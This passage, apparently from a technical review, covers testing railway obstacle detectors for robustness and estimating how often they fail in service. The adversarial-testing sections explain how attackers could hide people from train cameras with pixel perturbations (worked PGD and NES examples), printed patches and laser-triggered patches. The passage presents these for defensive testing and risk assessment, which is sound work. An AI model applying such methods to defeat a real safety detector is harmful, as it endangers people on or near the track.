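$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{sections reached, over all units}}{k \times \text{number of units}}$$

With $k = 100$ and two units, there are 200 sections. If the test images reach 50 sections of one unit and 25 of the other, coverage is 37.5%. Other versions count outputs outside the usual range, or units that are among the most active in their layer for at least one image.

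In Beijing, k-multisection coverage rose from 37.5% on the original images to 47.8% on the expanded set. The researchers take this as evidence that the expanded set tests the network more thoroughly and helps reveal hidden defects. The increase is large for 10% more images, which suggests that the altered images put the network into unfamiliar states.

However, adding images to a test set can never lower coverage, so some increase was likely whatever the researchers added. A fairer comparison would add the same number of unaltered photographs. Coverage also does not measure whether the network's answers are right. Tests could reach every section while the detector missed every person, and images of static might raise coverage without providing any information about how the detector would perform on a train.

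Researchers in the German projects were more doubtful about neural coverage. ITPower's *KI-LOK* report says that the partners considered measuring it but that it "turned out not to be effective". Grossmann and colleagues cite a study that found only a limited correlation between neuron coverage and robustness, so raising the simple measures did little to make a network more robust. They add that the study left out more complex measures, including one modelled on a strict coverage rule for conventional safety software. The Beijing paper cites work in which tests based on that rule found more defects than random tests, but only in small networks with at most five hidden layers and 400 units.

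Otte and colleagues also cite criticism of neuron coverage, which led them to design their method differently. DeepTest, an earlier tool for self-driving cars, searched randomly through pairs of image changes for ones that raised coverage. The Siemens search instead maximises the network's error, so any case it finds is by definition a failure.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *KI-LOK* report concluded that existing coverage measures do not suit segmentation networks, which classify each pixel separately. Its "pixel-wise testing" still uses the network's internal activity but, unlike plain coverage, relates it to mistakes. The method traces a pixel's label back to the patch of the image that determined it and records the activity of the network's units along the way. The tester compares these records for correctly and wrongly labelled pixels, then uses groups of similar errors to design new tests.

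Neuron coverage is best used as a hint about gaps in the tests. Low coverage may justify collecting more varied images, but high coverage should not count as evidence of robustness in a safety case.

### Other sensors in the same weather

The camera-based detectors trained on *SynRailObs* also failed in fog and darkness, which is one reason designers add lidar and radar. These sensors need to be tested with their own perturbations. Motion blur has little effect on lidar, but raindrops reflect its pulses and create points where there is no object.

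Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end railway obstacle detection enhanced by point cloud segmentation*, report a lidar system that removes 81.61% of the points caused by rain. If a shower produces 10,000 false points, about 1,840 remain, and the number of false alarms depends on whether these form clumps that look like an object. The system found 90% of 15 cm cubes within 50 m. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at 36 km/h or less.

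Radar has an advantage in fog and rain because its waves are much longer than light waves and scatter less from small droplets. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) reviews sensors at level crossings and describes field tests in which radar found more obstacles than cameras, especially far away. Radar was worse at locating them and could merge two neighbouring objects into one. Yan and Bengtsson consider this acceptable because finding an obstacle matters more than counting obstacles. That is reasonable at a crossing, where anything in the marked zone is a danger. But on a moving train, merging a person on the track with a post beside it could put the obstacle in the wrong place.

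They also list what a detector at a crossing should ignore, including newspapers, cardboard boxes, falling snow and heavy rain. Draft Swedish rules would require a detector to detect a human-sized object but disregard paper and settled snow. Weather tests therefore have to include scenes of empty track, where the tester adds snow or rain and checks that the detector still reports no obstacles.

Testing each sensor separately can make the combination look safer than it is. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of people in fog, and the train brakes if either one detects a person. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same person 1% of the time. If the same dense patches of fog cause both to fail, the figure could be as high as 10%. To measure the actual rate, testers need recordings from all the sensors in the same fog at the same moment, or a simulator that applies each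 disturbance consistently across them.

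## Testing with adversarial perturbations

The Siemens search combined rain, blur and other realistic disturbances until the track network failed. Adversarial tests can also use changes that don't resemble weather. A test may alter any pixels to cause the largest error, within a stated limit on the total change, or it may add a printed pattern or a beam of light to the scene. The result depends heavily on which changes the tester allows, so the tester has to write them down before the test.

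### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the American standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by these three criteria.

An attacker might want to hide a person from the detector or make it report an obstacle that does not exist. Research on cars also covers mislabelling, such as making a car look like a bus, but a train has to stop for both. On a railway, it is more dangerous if the system places a person on the neighbouring track, and an attacker could cause this error by disturbing only the network that finds the track.

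A white-box attacker has the network's structure and weights. A black-box attacker sees only its outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the structure without the weights. In a presentation of the taxonomy, Vassilev lists query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the results, as a separate capability. A passenger has no query access to a train's computer, but someone who obtains a spare detector unit can submit millions of images to that unit.

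The attacker's access determines which changes to test and for how long.

| What the attacker can change | Extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Image data between camera and computer | Every pixel | As long as the intrusion lasts |
| Objects on or beside the track | The pixels that show the object | From when the camera can resolve the object until the train passes |
| Light reaching the lens | Stripes or glare over part of the image | While the beam hits the camera |

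The duration follows from the required detection distance. In the example requirement for a train at 130 km/h, the detector had to report a person by the time they were 690 m away. If it can normally report them from 900 m, an attacker has to hide the person for 210 m, which the train covers in 5.8 seconds, or about 145 frames at 25 frames per second. An attacker who wants to stop the train with a false obstacle may need only a few frames.

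Testers should normally assume white-box knowledge, even if a real attacker is unlikely to have it, because the developer already has the weights and using them makes the search for adversarial perturbations much faster. If the supplier withholds the weights, an assessor can run only black-box tests, which may miss failures that a white-box test would find.

### One step of a white-box attack

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, a team that includes researchers from the train manufacturer Alstom and the French railway SNCF, write the attack as an optimisation problem with a size limit:

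$$\delta^{*} \in \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(D(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $D$ is the detector, $x$ the image, $y$ the correct output and $\delta$ the change to the image. The loss $L$ grows as the detector gets closer to the error the attacker wants. The changed image must also be valid, with every brightness between 0 and 1.

To hide objects, the attacker can use a loss that grows as the confidence scores fall. The loss has to cover all the boxes that the network proposes, because a detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one person. If the attack suppresses only the best box, the next best may take its place.

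A toy detector with three pixels shows how the search works. Its score is

$$s(x) = 10x_1x_2 - 5x_3^2 - 2$$

and it reports an obstacle when $s$ is above zero. For the image (0.60, 0.50, 0.40), the score is 0.20. The gradient is $(10x_2,\ 10x_1,\ -10x_3)$, which gives (5, 6, −4). Darkening the first two pixels and brightening the third therefore lowers the score. The attacker moves each pixel by 0.01 in the helpful direction, calculates the gradient again and takes another step. If the size limit is 0.015, the second step goes too far, and the attacker pulls each pixel back to the limit.

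| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| After one step | 0.590 | 0.490 | 0.410 | 0.051 |
| After two steps | 0.580 | 0.480 | 0.420 | −0.098 |
| Pulled back to the limit | 0.585 | 0.485 | 0.415 | −0.024 |

The detector now misses the obstacle. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and testers run it on real detectors with millions of pixels and many more steps. Lébé and colleagues used 40 steps for PGD and 50 to 100 for other attacks, which was enough for the search to reach the perturbation size limit on every network.

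With a limit of 0.01, no change could flip the toy detector's answer, because the score falls steadily in each helpful direction and is still 0.051 at the limit. With a real network, a failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, because a better search might find one.

A requirement that limits the size of perturbations needs to state the image size as well as the norm and the limit. One of the limits that Lébé and colleagues use is 2 in the $p=2$ norm. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, a perturbation of this size changes each value by about one brightness step out of 255. In a full-HD image, it changes each value by only a fifth of a step.

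### Attacking through the outputs alone

A black-box tester can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and watching the score. The tester can raise and then lower one value at a time, but this takes two queries per value. A full-HD colour image has 6.2 million values, so estimating the gradient once would take 12.4 million queries, or nearly six days at 25 images per second.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once in random directions. For each direction $u_i$, the tester measures how fast the score changes along it, multiplies the direction by that number, and averages the results:

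$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s(x+\sigma u_i) - s(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

The small number $\sigma$ sets the size of the trial changes. NES usually draws the directions from a bell curve, but the toy detector is easier to follow with steps of plus or minus one:

| Direction | Rate of change of the score | Rate × direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 7 | (7, 7, 7) |
| (1, −1, 1) | −5 | (−5, 5, −5) |
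| (1, 1, −1) | 15 | (15, 15, −15) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 3 | (3, −3, −3) |
| **Average** | | **(5, 6, −4)** |

The average equals the gradient from the white-box calculation. With only the top two directions, the estimate would have been (1, 6, 1), which would push the third pixel the wrong way. With millions of pixels, the tester cannot try every direction, so the estimate stays rough and the attack needs more steps. But 50 directions take only 100 queries, or four seconds at the same speed.

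Other black-box attacks try random changes and keep any that lower the score, instead of estimating a gradient. Both approaches are harder if the detector returns only a final list of boxes without confidence scores, because most small changes then have no visible effect.

### Attacks on railway images

Researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai published early attacks on railway detectors. *Two Improved Methods of Generating Adversarial Examples against Faster R-CNNs* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adapted existing attacks to a network for tram perception. *Adversarial Example Generation Method for Vehicle Environment Perception System* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacked YOLOv3, a fast object detector, using 1,094 images from a tram line in Shenzhen.

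For the hiding attack, their loss was the sum of the confidence scores of all detected objects. Each step moved every pixel by 0.02 against the gradient. In the published examples, the detector no longer finds the objects when the change to each pixel is limited to 0.05. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 13 levels on a 255-level scale, much more than the 2 levels in the earlier example requirement. In a separate test on 115 images, the researchers made the detector report cars as buses. They altered image files and did not place anything in front of a tram.

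In a more recent study, *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined simulated rain, snow, fog and similar disturbances with one of two black-box attacks, StrRS and DAG-NES. The name DAG-NES suggests that it combines the NES method with dense adversary generation, an older attack on object detectors. The table gives the average drops they reported in October 2025.

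| Measure | Natural disturbances with StrRS | Natural disturbances with DAG-NES |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.34% | 38.72% |
| Recall | 90.18% | 61.90% |
| mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 | 87.20% | 54.43% |
| mAP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 | 88.81% | 62.96% |

These drops are probably relative, because a fall of 88.81 percentage points in the strictest measure would require a starting score of at least 88.81 out of 100, which few detectors reach. If recall started at 0.90, StrRS combined with the weather would reduce it to 0.09, and DAG-NES combined with the weather would reduce it to 0.34.

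The figures combine the effects of the weather and the attacks, so they don't measure the damage from the attacks alone. If a network had already lost half its recall in fog, a weak attack would be enough to remove most of the rest. Testers should report recall under four conditions: clean images, weather alone, attack alone, and both together. The strength of the attack matters just as much. Losing 90% of recall to a change of one or two brightness steps would be alarming, but with 30 steps a person might also struggle to read the image. For the same reason, StrRS can be called the stronger attack only if both attacks had the same size limit and number of queries.

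It is also doubtful that these attacks targeted an obstacle detector. In a follow-up paper on defences, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Rail Detection via Frequency Domain Denoising*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say that attacks and defences lack testing on "actual track defect data". Cui also co-wrote *High Robust Track Surface Defect Detection Method Based on Computer Vision Technique* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector trained on subway inspection images to find damaged track. If the October study used similar images, its detector missed damaged rails rather than people. The result would still be a warning about this family of networks, but the 90% is not a reliable estimate of the share of obstacles an attacked train would miss.

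### From an image file to a moving train

An attacker beside the line can put up a printed pattern, known as an adversarial patch, but can't set individual pixels in the camera's image. The patch therefore has to work at whatever angle, distance and light the camera records it in. The best evidence on whether patches can do this comes from road vehicles.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built *REAP*, a test that uses 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs. Their software draws an adversarial patch on each sign, matching the photograph's perspective, brightness and contrast. They checked this method against photographs of 44 real signs with printed patches, then used the patches to try to hide signs from three detectors whose weights they knew.

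A patch of 25 × 25 cm raised the share of signs that the detectors missed or misread by 11 to 18 percentage points. The detectors could still read most signs with one patch twice that size, but with two of the larger patches on each sign, the three detectors failed on 50%, 63% and 73% of signs. The claim that realistic patches mostly fail is therefore true only of small ones. Hingun and colleagues point out that people can easily notice patches this large, but on a driverless line hours may pass before anyone looks.

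Simpler simulations gave much higher failure rates. One detector the team had trained to resist attacks failed on 77% of artificial signs with a medium patch, but on only 24% of real ones. Lighting made more difference than perspective, since a patch pasted in at full brightness stands out more than ink on a sign in the shade. A railway tester who pastes bright patterns into RailSem19 images would probably overestimate the danger. The artificial test also ranked the types of sign differently from the realistic one, so it does not reliably show which types a detector is most likely to fail on.

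Attackers usually lack the target network's weights, so they have to develop a patch on other networks and hope it transfers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports testing published attacks against commercial traffic sign recognition systems. Some attacks were highly reliable against particular functions but did not generalise, so success was much lower overall. If a system keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it, an attack has to hide the sign from every detection attempt during the approach.

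Newer attacks are designed to transfer better between detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD. With the patch on each object, SSD's mAP on everyday photographs was 32.1. With plain grey, white or noisy patches in the same position, it was between 52.1 and 56.9, so the pattern itself lowered mAP by 20 to 25 points and the rest of the loss came from covering part of the object. When the team included SSD in the optimisation alongside YOLOv5, its mAP fell to 21.0, which shows that the attack was weaker against a detector it had not been optimised against, though still effective.

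These results are consistent with the failed attacks on commercial cars, because SSD is a published research network, whereas a carmaker's system has unknown training data and further processing around the network. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and filmed them, but reported no success rates for those tests. Railway detectors could resemble either the research network or the carmaker's system. The Beijing metro detector uses YOLOv5s, a small version of one of the two networks used in the optimisation. When a supplier builds on a public network, attackers can develop their attacks on a close substitute for the supplier's detector.

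Adversarial patterns are easier to use against trains than against cars in some ways and harder in others. Rails bring every train past a given point on the same path and at the same camera height, so a pattern beside the track needs to work from fewer viewpoints than one beside a road. But trains must detect obstacles from much further away. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sheet one metre wide spans 40 pixels at 50 m but fewer than three at 690 m, where a fine pattern blurs into a plain patch. A person also appears tiny at that distance, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to hide them. Only a test at the required distance can show which effect is stronger.

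*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest reach of these attacks. Its patch is harmless until a laser shines into the camera. The attack succeeded in 91.9% of attempts at 50 m, compared with 59% at 7 m for an earlier attack triggered by sound. The attackers need a camera of the same model and, ideally, knowledge of the network. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop within 50 m only from 36 km/h or less, so hiding a person over the last 50 m matters mainly for trams and slow movements in yards. A faster train should have detected the person long before. Creating a false obstacle also matters at higher speeds, because a train at 130 km/h takes 1.4 seconds to cover 50 m, which is long enough to capture 35 frames and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

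How the software combines frames can decide whether a hiding attack works. Suppose an attack has a 95% chance of hiding the person in each of the 145 frames in the earlier example, independently of the other frames. If a single detection is enough to brake, the attack has a 0.06% chance of success. If the software waits for three detections in a row to avoid false alarms, the attack succeeds about 98% of the time. In practice, neighbouring frames are very similar, so failures come in runs and the two figures would be closer together. But a filter that works well in false-alarm tests can still make attacks much easier, so testers should attack the whole chain up to the brake command.

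### Lidar, radar and combined sensors

There appears to be no published adversarial test of lidar, radar or combined sensors on a railway. The nearest evidence again comes from cars. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses a neural network to generate the moving clouds of lidar points that mist or smoke would cause, adds them to vehicles in public driving recordings, and uses the altered recordings to attack 3D object detectors. These perturbations are close to natural ones, and railways could repeat the experiment with their own lidar recordings.

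How a second sensor affects an attack depends on the braking rule. If the train brakes when either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a person, but only one to stop the train. If the train brakes only when both report an obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide a person. The outcome is harder to predict when a single network combines the sensors, because a disturbance in the camera image could also change how the network uses the lidar points. A tester should therefore run the search against the combined output, first letting it change one sensor's data and then both.

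### Training on attacked images

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked images. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that do best against the worst change the attack can find:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(D_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

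A five-step attack on every image makes training roughly six times as expensive, because each step needs its own pass through the network.

Hingun and colleagues trained their detectors this way and tested them on realistic patches. The table gives the percentage of signs missed or misread, before and after adversarial training.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 → 3.1 | 18.5 → 21.0 | 14.1 → 9.4 |
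| Small | 15.4 → 3.8 | 33.7 → 22.5 | 32.0 → 1.8 |
| Medium | 22.4 → 6.1 | 42.7 → 27.1 | 35.4 → 1.2 |
| Two medium | 50.0 → 13.9 | 72.8 → 57.7 | 62.8 → 3.6 |

The gains are large, except for YOLOF with the biggest patches. But after adversarial training, DINO failed on fewer signs with patches than without them. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to the patches used in training. To check whether their attack was too weak, they made a separate patch for each sign and also tried patches developed on other networks. The separate patches were the most effective, as expected, but still fooled DINO on less than 3% of signs in a simpler version of the test. Railway testers should make the same checks. If a patch developed on another network causes more failures than a direct attack, the direct attack is probably flawed.

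Adversarial training usually makes the network worse on ordinary images. Estimates of the cost vary:

- **Traffic signs.** Hingun and colleagues put the loss at about 5 points of mAP in their conclusion, although their main results show no loss. The figure may come from the simpler version of the test, which was the only one in an earlier edition of the paper.
- **Everyday photographs.** *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. With attacks of up to 4 brightness steps on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, the robust networks classified 50% to 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.58% for the reference network. Some of that gap comes from different network designs, but a substantial loss remains when the designs match.
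- **Object detectors.** According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), all the adversarial training schemes it reviews lowered accuracy. RobustDet, a network designed to reduce this conflict, did better but still scored at least 20 points of mAP lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

The loss of accuracy on clean images also depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests two networks that recognise where a photograph was taken. When clean accuracy could fall by no more than 5 points, ordinary adversarial training made neither network more robust, while the paper's new method reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack. Ordinary adversarial training eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3%, but lost about three times as much clean accuracy. Recognising places is quite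 different from finding obstacles, so a railway developer would have to measure the trade-off again.

A network trained against one attack also may not resist others. Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD, a version of SSD that limits how quickly its class scores can change as the image changes. On attacks not used in training, an adversarially trained LipSSD scored up to 15 mAP points higher than an adversarially trained SSD without the limit. A single setting controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. However, the limit does not cover the part of the network that positions the boxes, and a train needs those positions to assign a person to the right track. The tests used everyday photographs and images of roads and runways, but none of railways.

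For railways, Cui and colleagues combined adversarial training with a filter that removes fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies. They report gains of 62.1% in accuracy and 62.8% in mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Their second defence, which introduces attacked images gradually while training one network to imitate another, raised recall by 13.5% and the same mAP measure by 20.0%. In an obstacle detector, the filter could also remove distant people, since a person 300 m away is less than three pixels wide in the usual example. A tester should therefore measure recall at each distance with the filter on, and include the filter in the attack, since an attacker who knows about it will do the same.

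### Whether crafted attacks deserve priority

Otte and colleagues consider crafted inputs unlikely in practice and are more concerned about natural perturbations. Rain and blur affect train cameras every week, but no published case shows a pattern hiding a person from a train. A saboteur also has simpler methods, such as putting an obstacle just beyond a curve, where neither a driver nor a detector could see it in time.

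A security assessor would reply that attacks are deliberate and do not occur at a natural rate, so the absence of past attacks does not show that future ones are unlikely. The low success rates of attacks on commercial cars are also averages, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Both sides have a point, and the cost of adversarial training shows where they disagree. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 1% of people normally and 90% under attack, while an adversarially trained one misses 3% and 10%. If $q$ is the share of encounters in which someone is attacking the detector, the trained network misses fewer people overall only when

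$$0.80\,q > 0.02\,(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above 2.4%, or about one encounter in 41. That is far more attacks than any railway has reason to expect today, so with these invented numbers adversarial training would cost lives. If it raised ordinary misses only from 1% to 1.1%, the threshold would fall to about one encounter in 800. The security assessor's objection is that $q$ depends on the detector itself, because a known weakness attracts attacks.

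This calculation applies to retraining. Testing does not make the detector worse, and it is quick by comparison. A white-box search of 1,000 steps on each of 500 images takes about seven hours at 20 steps per second, compared with about 25 days for the full Siemens search. A project can therefore run the pixel attack on every new version of the network and use the failures to find weak scenes. Tests with printed patterns take more work. The best places to start them are tram lines and slow sections near public paths, where a pattern is large in the image and people can easily put one up.

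## Estimating how often the detector will fail in service

Searching for rain, blur or pixel changes that make a detector fail shows where it is weak, but not how often it will fail in service. An assessor needs a failure rate to compare with a limit such as 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and an upper bound on that rate, because a detector can do well in a short test by luck.

### From test counts to a bound

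If a detector misses each obstacle with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no miss in $n$ independent test cases is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no miss can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To support a miss probability below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 cases without a miss. Supporting one below 1 in a million takes about 3 million, and each miss raises the number of cases needed.

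| Misses seen | Cases needed for 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance. Someone who keeps adding cases after each miss until the bound looks acceptable will pass too many bad detectors.

The cases also have to be independent, and video frames are not. Two minutes of video at 25 frames per second contain 3,000 frames, but if they all show one man walking along one track, they are worth little more than a single case. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

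$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per encounter and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within one encounter are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 600 encounters of 100 frames each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 60,000 frames count as about 1,190 cases.

Waiting for enough real encounters would take too long. If a train meets a person on the track once every 5,000 hours, 3,000 encounters take 15 million hours, or 30 years for a fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year. Testers therefore use collected images and combine several imperfect detectors, hoping that they won't all fail at once.

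### The Bremen design

A group led from the University of Bremen has taken this calculation from test images to an hourly rate. In mid-2023, Gleirscher and colleagues published the assessment, which covers driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. That December, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues corrected one of its figures and worked out the statistics in detail in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). Their report comes from an aviation project led by Airbus, but they used the freight train as their example because they did not yet have enough aircraft data.

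The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel interprets the image with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing, although two differently trained networks are allowed. A voter compares the results. If either channel reports an obstacle, the voter reports one, and if the channels give different distances, it reports the shorter one. It raises a failure flag if their results keep differing.

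The full system has three such modules and a second voter, which brakes the train as soon as the modules disagree. An obstacle therefore goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

### The fault tree

A fault tree works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Here the hazard is a missed obstacle, which the researchers trace to two main causes in a single module. The channels may disagree while a temporary hardware fault stops the voter from handling the disagreement. Or both channels may fail at once, because both cameras deliver bad images or both image-processing programs miss the obstacle.

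Gleirscher and colleagues exclude ordinary programming and design errors from their estimates, reasoning that engineers will develop the hardware and software to SIL 4. They count random hardware faults and obstacles that the channels fail to recognise, and the unrecognised obstacles account for most of the estimated failures.

### Estimating the misses of one channel

The simplest estimate treats the network as a black box. The tester shows it $n$ obstacle images and divides the number of misses by $n$. Peleska and colleagues calculate that if the network misses about 4% of the images, the tester needs 367,702 images to be 99.9% confident that the true miss rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the estimate. With a margin of one percentage point, about 3,800 images would be enough.

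They object to this method mainly because nobody can show that the images are independent. Images that look varied to a person may all affect the network in similar ways and leave many of its internal connections untested.

One proposed method sorts images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without the network's answer changing at any point. Some classes contain correctly detected obstacles, and others contain misses or false alarms. The tester estimates the probability of each class and adds up the probabilities of those that contain misses.

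This requires enough images to hit every known class at least once. It is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to own every card in a series. If class $i$ has probability $p_i$ and there are $\ell$ classes, the expected number of images is

$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

The group's worked example has ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, making 330 rare classes, and each class turns up in about one image in 8,250. By the formula, it takes an average of 52,617 images for every class to appear at least once. Since that is only an average, the researchers use larger batches of 90,000 images, and five batches make 450,000. The estimated miss rate is 2.0%, with an upper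 bound of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence.

That 2% is a share of all the images, half of which show a clear track. The detector therefore misses the obstacle in 4% of the images that contain one, and the risk calculation should use this rate.

There may also be a class that no test image belongs to. The group assumes that the detector misses every image in such a class and adds the class's probability to the total. If none of 450,000 images belongs to a new class, the rule of three bounds that probability at about 3/450,000, or 1 in 150,000, at 95% confidence. The bound covers only scenes that could have come up in the image collection. If nobody photographed people lying between the rails, more images from the same collection won't reveal that such scenes are missing.

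All the inputs to this example are invented because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed in 2023. The researchers had tried their method of finding classes on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Later datasets such as RailGoerl24 only partly fill the gap, because many of their images come from the same videos.

### From six channels to an hourly rate

The group combined the channels in a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with a probability for each move between them. In one processing cycle, each channel senses, interprets and passes on its result, and then the voter decides. Each step has a chance of error, such as "obstacle present" turning into "no obstacle". A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in an undetected failure. The miss rates of the two channels stay in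 the result as unknowns, so an assessor can insert measured values later.

If both channels miss 4% of obstacles, independently, one module produces these results:

| Result | Probability | Module's output |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels find the obstacle | 92.16% | Obstacle |
| Only one channel finds it | 7.68% | Obstacle, with a failure flag |
| Neither channel finds it | 0.16% | No obstacle |

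Faults in the cameras and the voter make almost no difference, so the module's miss probability is close to the product of the two channels' rates. With $\lambda$ for the number of obstacles or degraded images per hour, the rate for three modules is

$$\text{HR} = \lambda\,(p_c\,p_n)^3$$

where $p_c$ and $p_n$ are the miss rates of the conventional and the neural channel. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two such events a day. The result is 2/24 × 0.0016³, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, about 300 times better than their limit of 10⁻⁷.

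One module alone would fail at 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The first paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the correct value, and the December report corrects it. The error does not affect the result for three modules. Other values are also worth recomputing. For two channels that each miss 10%, the product is 0.01, but the report gives 0.005 as the top of its range.

### How much depends on the inputs

The 4% comes from published work on image recognition, not from a railway test at the required detection distance. If the channels are independent, this hardly matters, because the system would still meet the limit if each channel missed 10% of obstacles. The assumed frequency of two events a day looks cautious. With one event every 5,000 hours, the calculated rate would be about 400 times lower.

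The formula does not include the second voter. SIL 4 permits a dangerous failure rate of up to 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 30 times the 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ calculated for all the channels together. The system could still meet the limit of 10⁻⁷, but the calculated rate is not credible for the system as a whole. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not make the voter more reliable, and leave a redundant voter to future work.

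The network in the calculation outputs either a type of obstacle or no obstacle. Its output doesn't include which track the obstacle is on, so an assessor would have to add the chance of wrongly locating a person on the neighbouring track.

The design also makes false alarms more frequent, since any of the six channels can stop the train. The group did not calculate how often this would happen. If each channel processed ten images a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one of every 1,000, some channel would raise a false alarm about every 17 seconds. The voters would therefore need obstacle reports from several images in a row before braking.

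Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would allow a more tolerant rule, under which the train keeps going if two of the three modules report a clear track. With a 4% miss rate per channel, this rule gives a failure rate of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about six times the limit. To meet the limit, each channel's miss rate would have to be no more than about 2.5%.

The redundancy argument also faces a legal difficulty, because EN 50129 lets engineers claim credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, and a network that overlooks a certain kind of obstacle has a systematic fault. The group therefore turns to UL 4600 and ISO 21448, which allow for imperfect training. The argument is admissible under these standards, but it is still correct only if the channels fail independently.

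### When the channels fail together

Two channels that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 will both miss the same one only once in a million cases if their misses are unrelated. If a share $\beta$ of the misses has a cause that affects both, the joint probability is

$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $\beta = 5\%$, this gives about 5 in 100,000, some 50 times higher. The independent part of the formula shrinks quickly as channels are added, but the common part does not shrink at all. Applied to the Bremen design, with 4% misses per channel and two events a day, it gives these rates per hour:

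| Modules | All misses independent | 5% of misses common to all channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The third module improves the first column by a factor of more than 600 but does not change the second. The failure rate can stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour only if no more than about one miss in 33,000 has a cause that affects all six channels.

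Weather is the obvious common cause of failure across channels. Gleirscher and colleagues exclude it from the calculation by assuming that the cameras can detect when their view is obscured. In dense fog, successive images are identical and contain no shapes, and in snow they look like white noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train should stop.

That check works for weather that completely blocks the camera's view, but moderate fog is harder to detect. With 300 m of visibility, as in the earlier fog example, a person 150 m away loses most of their contrast, while the track just in front of the train keeps about 90%. The image still contains many clear shapes, so it would pass the check even though every channel is now more likely to miss the person.

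Even a modest effect of this kind overturns the result. Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles in clear air, which covers 90% of encounters, and 31% in haze, which covers the rest. The average miss rate is still 4%. But even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather, all six miss the obstacle in 31%⁶ of hazy encounters. The hazard rate becomes 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 74 times the limit and about 20,000 times the published figure.

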